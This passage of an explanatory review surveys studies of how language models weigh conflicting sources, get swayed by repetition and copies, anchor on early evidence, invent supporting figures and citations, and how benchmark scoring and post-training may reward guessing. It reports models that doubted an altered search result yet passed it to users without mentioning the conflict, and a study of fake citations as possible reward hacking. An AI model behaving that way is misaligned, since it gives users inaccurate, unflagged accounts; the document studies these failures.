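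The condition disappeared between the plan and the draft, and the programme's name reappeared between the draft and the summary. The word "may" remained, but a reader would take it for ordinary caution and couldn't know that the programme came from a story. Ahdritz and Kleiman call this a common pattern in Gemini's failures. The trace shows that the warning was in the context when Gemini wrote the summary, but it cannot show why Gemini used the story, because a trace is not a complete record of what produced an answer.

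The central finding of the SMeL Test is that every model could identify the better sources but still used the worse ones. The paper reports no scores for that ability, so it is hard to judge how far the models' use of sources fell short of it.

### The gap in models of 2026

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, measured both what models recognise and what they choose. They gave 13 models invented scenarios in which two observers contradict each other, one reporting A and the other B. One observer had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. A second version of each scenario swapped these records and left everything else alone. In separate requests, the model said which observer had the better record and which report it supported. The effect of the swap is

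Δ = P(choose B | B's observer has the better record) − P(choose B | A's observer has the better record)

Suppose A and B are equally likely at first, the better observer is right 7/8 of the time, and the other is right half the time. If the better observer reports B, the odds in favour of B are (7/8 ÷ 1/8) × (1/2 ÷ 1/2), or 7 to 1. A model that always chose the likelier report would change its answer at every swap, giving a Δ of 100 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues do not mark either choice as correct, since the evidence does not establish which is true.

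| Model | Identified the better record (%) | Effect of the swap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 |

These seven models were almost equally good at identifying the better observer, but the effect of that knowledge on their choices ranged from nothing to a complete reversal. GPT-5.4 gave an observer's record very little weight, but it was not simply careless with evidence, since its choices moved by 70 points depending on whether reports came from separate observations or a shared one. When a trusted document settled the question, all seven models answered correctly in about 97% to 100% of cases, so a test with known answers would have missed these differences in their choices.

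GPT-6 Sol's result suggests that language models can avoid this gap. But a record of "7 out of 8" is much easier to use than the address of an unfamiliar blog, so Sol's score is only weak evidence of how the model would treat such a blog.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in conditions closer to ordinary use. The models searched the web for answers to 418 factual questions, and the researchers altered the results before the models read them. When the altered results contained a plausible wrong answer, the models gave that answer in 68.0% of cases on average. They did so in 56.4% of cases even on questions they had answered correctly without searching. For example, all 14 knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several named a monkey, Albert II, after reading the altered results. This partly answers the objection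 to the SMeL Test's single-source task, because here the models could have relied on what they already knew.

Newer and stronger models did somewhat better. On a subset of the questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted the wrong answer about half the time. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, they adopted the wrong answer 33% to 40% of the time.

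Yang and colleagues found traces in which a model questioned an altered search result, and sometimes even stated the correct answer, before giving the user the altered one. It rarely mentioned the conflict to the user. Nothing marked the altered pages as weak, and preferring a search result to memory is often reasonable, for example on who holds an office now. The study is therefore better evidence about whether a model acts on its doubts than about how it judges sources.

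In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) found the same pattern with statistics that cannot be right. In one scenario, four sources in a workplace chat disagree about what share of customers a company keeps. One backs an unpopular estimate with a sample of 2,400 and a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. For a share near 75%, the standard error would be √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400), or about 0.9 points, so the interval should be about 3.5 points wide, nearly sixty times the reported width.

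Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, reviewed the claim on its own and identified this flaw in at least 95% of cases. In the chat, the five models with visible traces questioned the statistic in only 12% to 29% of cases. When they questioned it, they still endorsed the source about half to three-quarters of the time. In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that "something seems off" about an analyst's interval and then gave his analysis "significant weight". The other sources averaged about 82% and the analyst claimed 49%. Sonnet settled on 52% to 55%, more than four-fifths of the way from that average to the analyst's figure.

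The comparison is not quite fair to the models. The review prompt asked for a statistical check, which led every model to criticise sound claims too. Even with that prompt, the models mostly missed a subtler error in a marketing scenario, with GPT-5.4 doing best at 23%. The gap between knowing and acting is well supported for the impossible interval, but not for the subtler error when models couldn't find it even if asked to check.

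A model can also act on a doubt by wording a claim more cautiously. Turkish makes this easy to test because speakers choose between two past-tense verb endings, which can convey more or less commitment to a reported event. *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026) found that people used the more committed ending more often when the source was trustworthy. Many of the models did the same in some test formats, but not reliably in all of them.

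### Why models might not use what they know

Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that the problem starts in training. Models learn from text that isn't labeled by source, so they have to tell an encyclopedia entry from a joke mainly by style. They also seldom see several documents on the same subject together, so they get little practice comparing accounts. This is a conjecture, since Ahdritz and Kleiman did not train any models. Testing it would require two otherwise identical models, one trained with source labels and one without.

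Models have learned which sources are credible despite the missing labels in their training text. Gemini rated Reuters above an unknown site, and *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models which process both images and text have built-in credibility judgements of news outlets that agree with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. That study covers only eight outlets, most of them English-language. The missing labels more likely explain why this knowledge has so little influence on what a model copies, if they are to blame at all.

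The SMeL Test's lower scores on real news are consistent with models relying on style, since a Reuters report and an unreliable news site read more alike than Britannica and 4chan do, but the two sets of documents also differ in other ways. Pradhan and Goley tested the reliance on style more directly by varying only the presentation. Adding valid statistics to a plausible description of a method increased a source's influence on the answer, and adding impossible statistics produced about 74% of that increase. Technical jargon from the wrong field had almost no effect, so sounding scientific was not enough. The models responded to a method that suited the question but did not check whether the numbers fitted the method.

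Pradhan and Goley also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of two open models, using one subject for training and another for testing. It separated sound methods from misplaced jargon with scores of 0.83 and 0.92 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When several sources were present, it scored 0.52 and 0.56 at separating valid numbers from impossible ones, although it could usually separate them when the claim stood alone. At least in these two models, the signal that the numbers were wrong seems to fade once other sources are in the context.

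A third possible cause is that models tend to answer from whatever the context supplies. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with hints such as "My dog thinks the answer is (C)". Hints from a professor, a friend and a dog all made the suggested answer more likely. The professor's hints had the most influence, while the friend's and the dog's were nearly equal.

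The question is how much influence a hint should have. If a source is right with probability *r* on four-option questions and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, its hint should change the log-odds of the suggested answer (the logarithm of the odds) by

ln(3*r* / (1 − *r*))

At *r* = 90% the change is about +3.3. At *r* = 25% the source is only guessing, so the change is zero. Below 25% the change is negative, and the hint should count against the answer it suggests. Guo and colleagues told two of the models that a source was right 25% or even 0% of the time, and its hints still made the suggested answer substantially more likely. Both models could evidently use a negative hint, since they moved away from an option when the hint said it was wrong, but they did not treat a suggestion from a source that is always wrong as evidence against the suggested answer.

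Guo and colleagues propose that rewarding a model for agreeing with suggestions during training could produce this habit. When they rewarded a tiny model for following hints from both an informative and an uninformative source, it came to favour answers from both. This shows that such training can produce the habit, but they could not show that it had done so in the real models because they had no access to those models' training history. Larger models may also behave differently from the tiny ones they trained.

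Some models respond to a source's stated reliability. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a Gemma model adopted a source's wrong answer in 1.3% of cases when the prompt described the source as 20% reliable and in 58.6% when the prompt described it as 90% reliable. The rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3% for a Claude model, but only from 7.4% to 9.6% for a GPT model. The study does not specify how much trust would have been right, but its results rule out a general claim that models ignore a prompt's description of a source.

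Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing whether models have this knowledge but don't use it. They tested two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, whose choices barely depended on an observer's record, by restating the facts of each scenario in plain prose at the end of the prompt. The effect of swapping the records rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points in one model and from 4.6 to 13.6 in the other. When they instead listed the facts in a structured format and added a general rule for weighing evidence, the effect reached about 65 points in both. Irrelevant text of the same length did not produce similar increases. The restatement added no new evidence, so these two models had already processed the observers' records but given them little weight. In a smaller Qwen model, with 9 billion parameters, the effect stayed below one point under every version of the prompt, although the model identified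 the better observer 87% of the time.

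## Which sources win, and what repetition does

A model that gives each source its proper weight still has to combine them, and the right way to do that depends on where each source got its information. Suppose a source is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no claims. If it says yes, it multiplies the odds of yes by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. From even odds, one such source gives a probability of 70%. Five independent sources that all say yes multiply the odds by

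(0.7 / 0.3)⁵ ≈ 69

which gives a probability of about 98.6%. If four of the five copied the first, they would have said yes whether or not it was right. Each copy then multiplies the odds by 1, and the probability stays at 70%.

This calculation assumes that yes and no are initially equally likely, that a source is right equally often in both cases, that independent sources' errors are unrelated, and that no contrary sources have been left out. Many real sources are only partly independent. If each of the other four has a 50% chance of having copied the first and is otherwise independent, the probability that the answer is yes is about 87%. If the chance of copying is 90%, it is about 73%.

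Copying matters even more when the claim is a number. Suppose two sources are each right about a figure 70% of the time, and their errors are spread evenly over 99 wrong values. If they work independently, they will agree on the same wrong value only about once in 1,100 cases, so a figure they agree on is 99.8% likely to be right. If one copied the other, the figure is only 70% likely to be right. Real errors cluster on round numbers and common misreadings, so independent sources agree on a wrong value more often than this. Even so, when several pages give the same unusual figure, it is probably either right or copied from a common source.

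### Relevance and signs of credibility

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) reports an early experiment on which web pages persuade a model when their sources aren't named. The researchers used GPT-4 to write contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages on each side. A model then read one paragraph that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", and had to choose between the two answers. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gave that paragraph's answer. The researchers paired each paragraph with at least five opposing ones and showed each pair in both orders. They tested Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna, WizardLM, Claude Instant and GPT-4.

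In every model except GPT-4, paragraphs closer in meaning to the question won more often. Wan and colleagues then had Claude Instant edit the paragraphs. Adding scientific references, adding information or making the tone more objective had no effect or lowered the win rate, compared with a control edit that added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Stating at the start of a paragraph that it was about the question raised the win rate substantially, although this adds no evidence. People do pay attention to references and tone when they judge a website's credibility.

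The experiment could not show whether models favour reputable publishers, because Wan and colleagues gave the models no web addresses or dates and told them to use only the text. It also did not measure whether the side that won was right.

Later work by Chen and Koudas supports the finding about relevance. They also found that pages that closely fit the question get more citations. The finding about signs of credibility has held up less well, because the newer models that Pradhan and Goley tested did give extra weight to statistics, even impossible ones.

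### Which kinds of source win

*Whose Facts Win?* added the source labels that the 2024 experiment lacked. It covers 13 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The researchers made 7,440 pairs of tables about 373 fictional people, organisations, buildings and other entities. The tables in each pair differed in one value. For example, one table gives Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other gives 14 August 1987.

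The researchers then labelled the tables with invented sources of four types:

- government agencies, such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights"
- newspapers
- named individuals
- social media users, such as @GrantedMortal7505

The model had to choose one of the two values. If A is the value in the first table, the effect of the labels is

SP = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

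A positive SP means the first table's source helped its value more than the second table's source helped its own value. The researchers averaged SP over both orders of the tables because many models strongly favoured either the first or the second position.

All 13 models favoured a value with a named source over one marked "No source available". Overall, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second, ahead of individuals and social media users. Eleven models ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. The circulation advantage disappeared when the researchers relabelled the figure as an article ID, so the models were not simply favouring larger numbers. An individual's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

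Nothing in the task showed which value was right, so the ranking doesn't measure accuracy. A civil registry is a good source for a date of birth, but a government agency may be a poor source on its own failures. The models also saw only each source's name, and anyone can give a website an official-sounding name.

Most of the models chose a value even when they could decline. When the tables had sources and "Can't be answered" was a third option, nine of the 13 models gave that option an average probability of about 12% or less. The other four gave it 40% to 56%.

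### Repeating the weaker source's claim

The researchers next paired a government agency's claim with a conflicting one from social media users, and repeated the users' claim in three ways. The results table shows the average change in SP from a baseline of one table per side.

| How the social media claim appeared | Change in SP (points) | Value the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.90 | Social media |
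| One table that named both users | 6.17 | Government |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.04 | Social media |

The third row shows the clearest error. Pasting in the same user's table a second time should multiply the odds by exactly 1, yet it reversed the models' preference for government sources. Naming a second user without repeating the table had a much smaller effect, even though it might be real corroboration, so the models responded far more to how often the text appeared than to how many sources supported it. People make a similar mistake, known as the illusory truth effect, when a statement seems more accurate to them because they have seen it before.

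The researchers told the models to assess the sources' credibility and instructed them that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This weakened the effect, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original ranking.

A stronger correction combined additional training with a prompt to consider credibility. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the study, to give the same answer with a repeated table as the original model gave without one. The training minimised

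*L* = 0.2 × D(original, trained) + 0.8 × D(original, trained with repetition)

where D measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are. In both terms, "original" means the untrained model's answer when nothing is repeated. The first term preserves the model's preferences among sources, and the second penalises any change that repetition causes.

The correction worked on source types missing from its training examples, which contained only newspapers and individuals. When a government agency conflicted with an unsourced table, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.55 points, a reduction of 79.2%. The preference for the agency also fell, from 29.6 to 21.5 points, keeping 72.5% of its original size. When the agency conflicted with social media users, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points, while the preference for the agency rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

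This shows that training can greatly reduce the effect of repetition in one small model. However, the repeated tables were exact copies, which software could have deleted, as *Whose Facts Win?* acknowledges. The researchers did not test reworded copies, or models that reason before they answer.

### Copied and reworded reports

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested the effect of repetition using news reports. The researchers asked four models to judge 80 false claims about invented people, with and without supporting reports from invented outlets. The models accepted almost none of the claims without a report. The table gives the percentage they accepted with one or more reports.

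| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Ten copies from ten outlets | 44 | 50 | 100 | 85 |
| Three differently worded reports | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three copies, with a note that they reprint one story | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |

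Three copies from different outlets persuaded the two smaller models far more than one report did. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost every claim after one report, so repetition could add little. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones. They had no other knowledge of these people, so they relied on the reports.

Llama 3.2 3B accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet. *Whose Facts Win?* made models choose between two values, and the same model favoured the value that one user had repeated. Here, models could reject the claim, so the effect of repetition seems to depend partly on the task. The two smaller models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three, and the researchers ruled out the longer prompt as the explanation for phi4.

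Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that followed the note consistently, but it overcorrected. Three reports of one story should count as one report, and the model accepted 64% of the claims after one report. With the note, it accepted none, and it also rejected every true claim about an invented person. When a note described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, the model's acceptance rate fell from 100% to 36%. It treated the note as a warning about the claim, although the note only gave the number of sources.

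Without a note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim in differently worded reports. Different wording is weak evidence of independent reporting, because a language model can rewrite a story in seconds. AI-written pages that reword the same story may therefore be more persuasive than plain reprints.

Metales and colleagues also simulated a stream of news in which each false claim arrived with ten copies. When they showed the models only the earliest report from each detected group of copies, the share of copied false claims the models accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points. The share of true claims they accepted fell by 4.2 points or less on average.

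### Early and repeated evidence in research agents

The order in which sources arrive matters in practice. It should not, because multiplying the same odds in a different order gives the same product. As described earlier, ChatGPT's model cited the same page more often when it came first in a list. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) also reports order effects when evidence arrived in sequence, and a combined effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

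Order could matter more for deep research agents, because the first pages they read shape their later searches. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* with DeepHalluBench, a set of 100 research tasks. They chose 75 tasks on which two open-source agents had made the most errors, and created the other 25 by changing details of answerable questions until no answer existed. They tested six agents, from Google, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen, xAI (Grok) and Salesforce.

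The researchers reconstructed each agent's visible steps, split its text into single claims and checked each claim against the pages the agent had retrieved. The share of claims with no support in those pages ranged from 9.8% for Perplexity to 15.1% for Grok. The tasks were unusually difficult, so these are not typical error rates.

The agents used far fewer passages from the later stages of a search than from the early ones. They also tended to overlook more useful material late in the search, even when the later pages were more relevant. Zhan and colleagues call this an "Anchor Effect". Part of the decline may be harmless, since a later page can be highly relevant and still repeat what the agent already has. In the Google and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to other errors occurred in the first third of the work. An early error has more later steps to affect, so some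 of this pattern would appear even without a bias towards early evidence.

To test the effect of repetition, the researchers grouped retrieved passages with similar meanings and compared small and large groups among the most relevant quarter. The agents ignored 83.6% of the small groups and 74.4% of the large ones, and each of the six agents ignored a larger share of the small groups. The researchers conclude that agents favour repeated evidence, a tendency they call "Homogeneity Bias".

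The researchers' counting method weakens that conclusion. They counted a group as used if the agent used any passage in it, so a large group had more chances to be counted. Suppose the agent has no preference for repetition and every passage has a 5% chance of use, regardless of its group. The agent would then ignore about 90% of groups with two passages but only 74% of groups with six. Matching the groups for relevance does not remove this problem. A large group may also contain independent confirmations, which deserve extra weight. DeepHalluBench shows that agents use early and repeated material more, but the controlled experiments are better evidence that repetition itself persuades models.

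### When to follow the majority

Following the majority is reasonable when its members gathered their information separately and are each right more often than wrong. A better source can still outweigh several weaker ones. Suppose a source that is right 95% of the time contradicts a claim, which gives odds of 19 to 1 against it. Three independent sources that are each right 70% of the time support the claim and multiply the odds in its favour by 12.7, so it is still probably false. A fourth raises that factor to 29.6, making the claim more likely true than false. If those four copied one another, together they multiply the odds by only 2.33, and the odds are still about 8 to 1 against the claim.

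By this reasoning, a model that follows two social media users over a government agency isn't necessarily wrong. Two independent users who are each right 70% of the time would outweigh an agency that is right 80% of the time. The same reasoning doesn't justify following one user who posts the same thing twice.

The model's own expectations can make agreement look stronger than it is. In more than ten million trials with twelve models, Kawada and Kellis found that a suggested answer was more persuasive if the model already considered it likely. They describe the result as

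ln(final odds) = *w* × ln(initial odds) + evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, sets *w* at 1. In arithmetic tests, *w* was between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave their own initial answers too little weight. Even so, a suggestion was especially harmful when it matched an error the model was already likely to make. This could be a problem with AI-written pages. A page written by a similar model may contain the same errors the reading model tends to make, so the two could agree without any check of the fact.

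### Why text does not reveal copying

Copying is common in ordinary news. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-copies at other outlets and found them for 18.9%. The true share is probably higher, since their sample contained only about 28% of the collection and so lacked many matching articles. Of the 150 matched pairs they classified, 52 were copies of the same news-agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were syndicated content, 8 reproduced a press release, and 1 came from an aggregator. The other 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages.

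Their software compared short runs of words and caught 92% of lightly edited reprints, but it caught none of the 200 articles that each of three language models had rewritten. A second method compared the names, dates and numbers in two articles, on the theory that an independent reporter will add new ones. It caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it flagged only 17% of the pairs in which journalists had written different articles from the same source, because journalists usually add their own details. These articles look independent even though their central claim comes from one source.

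A rule that counts sources soon fails if software misses some copies. If the software catches each copy 92% of the time, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. The rule then counts the missed copy as a second source.

A model can make some use of information about where reports come from, as GPT-5.4 did when Zhang and colleagues told it whether reports came from separate observations or a shared one. Web pages seldom make this so clear, and the sources they name may be wrong. Different texts attribute the 60% closure figure to Symantec, Business Insider or NCSA, so a model that counted these attributions would find three sources for a number with no known origin.

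*Grading the Narrators* (2026) proposes a system that records the chain of sources behind each claim. Agreement between two chains raises a claim's grade only if they share no original source and no family of AI models. In tests on artificial chains whose origins the researchers knew, the system correctly left the grade unchanged in all eight situations where it should have, including when chains shared a source. In a test with real texts, it treated texts with different authors and publishers as independent and raised the grade in all 104 cases. The paper cautions that this result is weaker evidence without a check that the system also leaves the grade unchanged when it should. The pages that repeat the 60% figure might also be treated as independent, since they have different authors and publishers and credit different sources.

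## Why models invent supporting figures

A fabricated figure first appears in a model's answer, sometimes beside a link to a real study, whereas people had already published the 60% closure figure.

In April 2026 Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a research paper he had written with Kirsten Jack in 2018. The summary claimed the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%, and it misdated the paper to 2019. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026), Illingworth explains that he and Jack ran poetry workshops with two community groups and analysed the poems to learn what the participants thought about environmental change. They did not measure memory, and 27% appears nowhere in the paper.

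This is one author's account. He doesn't reproduce the summary or say whether Claude had the paper's full text, so Claude may have been working from little more than a title. But he knows what his own paper contains. He points out that a figure such as 27% "makes a sentence feel checked". He also reports that newer models make fewer such mistakes in his use, and that their summaries now more often overstate a real finding.

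### What a summary drops and what it adds

A claim can change in several ways between a source and a model's sentence. These three sentences are illustrations, not output from a model:

1. "One consultant believes that many small firms never recover from a cyberattack."
2. "Many small firms never recover from a cyberattack."
3. "About 40% of small firms never recover from a cyberattack."

The second sentence drops the attribution, which presents one person's opinion as fact. The third replaces "many" with 40%. A checker who looks only for invented numbers would catch the 40% but miss the lost attribution.

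Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested tools that journalists use and found that they lost attribution. The researchers collected 300 documents about the proposed US ban on TikTok, mostly news articles and legal papers. In July and August 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM (Google's tool for querying documents) five questions, giving them 10, 100 or all 300 of the documents. ChatGPT could not take all 300, so the researchers got 40 answers. One researcher checked every sentence.

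Twelve of the 40 answers (30%) contained at least one unsupported statement. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. The tools turned a senator's opinion from a hearing into an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers. Sometimes an answer included a hedge like "is seen as" but still omitted who held the view. The tools also described a document's purpose or audience with no basis in its text, such as calling an article "written for a general audience".

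Most of the errors did not involve invented entities or numbers, although several contained fabricated quotations. This counts against the idea that models given documents mainly err by inventing figures. But the answers contained only about 36 errors, all on one topic, and Hagar and colleagues call their results directional. Their broader questions also asked for arguments, which are less likely to call for a statistic than a question about how many firms close.

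Illingworth also describes a 2025 study that compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models generalised more broadly than the originals, although the Claude models stayed close to them. A broad generalisation resembles the second sentence above because it removes a limit the source placed on its claim.

### How the number gets written

A model with no firm memory of a number will still write one if the wording of the sentence calls for it. After "the workshops improved memory by", for example, the model might give 95% of the probability to numbers but only 6% to the most likely one. It would then write a number in about 95 of 100 samples, but the right number is likely only if the context or a firm memory from training supplies it.

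Once a model has written "improved memory by", it has almost no natural way to say that there is no figure. To abstain, it would have had to start earlier, with a sentence such as "The paper does not report an effect on memory". After the model writes "27%", the number is part of the context, so the next sentence may call the improvement substantial.

Asking for a number only "if you know" does not reliably prevent this. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three wrong dates in three attempts. They had asked for a day and a month, which had the same effect as the word "by", because only a date fits that format.

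A report's outline can also require facts that the search did not find. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 reports from each of two open research systems. GPT-5, acting as judge, found claims that the retrieved evidence did not support in 25 reports from Open Deep Research (run on GPT-5) and 80 from Step Deep Research (run on Step-3.5-Flash). Yu and colleagues suggest that Step Deep Research fabricated data to fill the required structure when evidence was missing. They counted unsupported claims of every kind, so the number that involved figures is unknown.

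### Why training leaves gaps

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors even if the text contains none. Their proof extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), in which Kalai and Santosh Vempala showed that a model that predicts text well should still produce some falsehoods.

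The proof compares writing a true statement with an easier task, recognising one. Imagine a test set that is half true statements and half randomly chosen errors. The model's own probabilities can sort them: a statement counts as "valid" if its probability exceeds 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Then

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |*V*| / |*E*| − δ

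Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text at that threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |*V*|/|*E*| is small too. Therefore, a model that can't recognise the right date can't reliably write it.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can reliably give one only if it appeared in the training text. The share of facts that appear exactly once in that text is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of them wrong. Many statistics are like birthdays. Nobody can work out from general knowledge that a survey found 43% rather than 38%, and the result may have appeared on only one web page.

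This limit applies to base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. Kalai and colleagues note that a program could avoid all errors by looking up answers in a database and replying "I don't know" to everything else. In their other argument, they try to explain why later training hasn't taught models to say "I don't know" more often.

### What test scores reward

In post-training, developers train a base model further to follow instructions and give useful answers. They judge the results partly by benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade every answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its scoring guide, an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer with a false detail.

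Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a chosen confidence level. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

points for giving it. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) simplifies this to *p* − *t*, so an answer is worth giving only if *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model with 30% confidence can then expect 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points and should abstain.

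| Confidence level *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 30% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The top row is ordinary right-or-wrong grading. With no penalty for wrong answers, the expected score for a guess is *p*, which is never below zero, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining.

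If two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, the one that guesses on the other 40 can rank higher than the one that abstains. The model that abstains scores 60. If the other guesses 10 of the 40 correctly, it scores 70 despite giving 30 false answers. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, the first model would still score 60, but the second would lose 90 points and finish at −20.

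### Objections to the incentive argument

The incentive argument requires only that training change the probability of a guess, not that the model deliberately choose to guess. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that a model cannot prefer guessing to abstaining, because it "does not choose between answering and not answering". It only computes the next token, so rewards can change the style of its text but can't stop it from generating text. That is true, but "I don't know" is also text, and training can make it more likely. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave that answer in 22% of the news cases in the SMeL Test. The objection does help explain a base model's errors, which occur before anyone rewards a guess.

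Another challenge is a mathematical proof that every language model will hallucinate on some possible input. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) concludes that, if the proof is correct, developers can only manage and disclose these errors. Kalai and colleagues reply that their lookup program never states a falsehood. The disagreement seems to depend on whether "I don't know" counts as a failure, which it doesn't for someone who wants no invented figures in a report.

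The scoring rule also assumes that a model's confidence is related to its accuracy. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Kalai and colleagues warn that post-training may weaken this calibration. Good calibration among four options also may not carry over to statistics, because a statistic could take thousands of values.

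A more serious weakness is that Kalai and colleagues don't show how strongly developers train for popular benchmarks, or that this training makes models guess more. They show that the benchmarks reward guessing, but write only that training for them "may" encourage it.

The argument also fits exam questions better than supporting figures, because a report can usually leave a figure out and still answer the question. Rewards for looking thorough might explain these unnecessary figures. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if training rewards length and confidence more than accuracy, models will shift towards detailed fabrications.

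### What happens when a prompt asks for sources

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested a version of that explanation on invented references. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it was supposed to measure. An invented reference fits this description if an evaluator counts references without checking them.

Naboulsi tested twelve models on 900 closed-book questions about US case law, science and medicine. A third of the questions were about well-known works, a third about obscure but real ones, and a third about works that did not exist. The models came from three open-weight families, Tülu 3 in two sizes and OLMo 2, each tested as a base model and after each of three stages of post-training. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its references didn't exist or didn't support its claim, and an answer without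 references counted as honest.

| Prompt | Base models (%) | Post-trained models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 9.0 | 34.2 |
| The question plus a request for at least two citations | 0.8 | 73.7 |

Asking for citations more than doubled the fabrication rate in post-trained models. Asking for an equally long answer without mentioning sources produced a rate 28.4 percentage points lower than asking for citations, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. Base models rarely cited anything, so their low rates aren't evidence of caution. After Naboulsi added more models, one of the base models also fabricated more when asked for citations.

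The size of the effect depends on a correction. The automatic checks had passed some doubtful references as real, so Naboulsi re-examined 6,852 of them. The correction raised the rate with the citation prompt from 57.2% to 73.7%. Before the correction, the gap from the length prompt was 12.6 points. A single annotator produced the human labels used to check the grading.

Naboulsi estimates that post-training raised the fabrication rate for obscure works from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after the last stage. Based on the reward-hacking account, Naboulsi had predicted a steeper rise for obscure works than for well-known ones, but the data showed no clear difference. A simple model that scored answers only on surface features of their citations rated post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output had more citations. An evaluator who counted references would therefore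 reward fabrication.

Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is a possible but unproven explanation. Ordinary instruction-following would also explain the result, since a model trained that way will produce two references when asked for two. Distinguishing the two explanations would require changing the reward during training, and Naboulsi did not train any models. A request for "a statistic to support this" might well have the same effect as a request for citations, but Naboulsi counted references, not figures.

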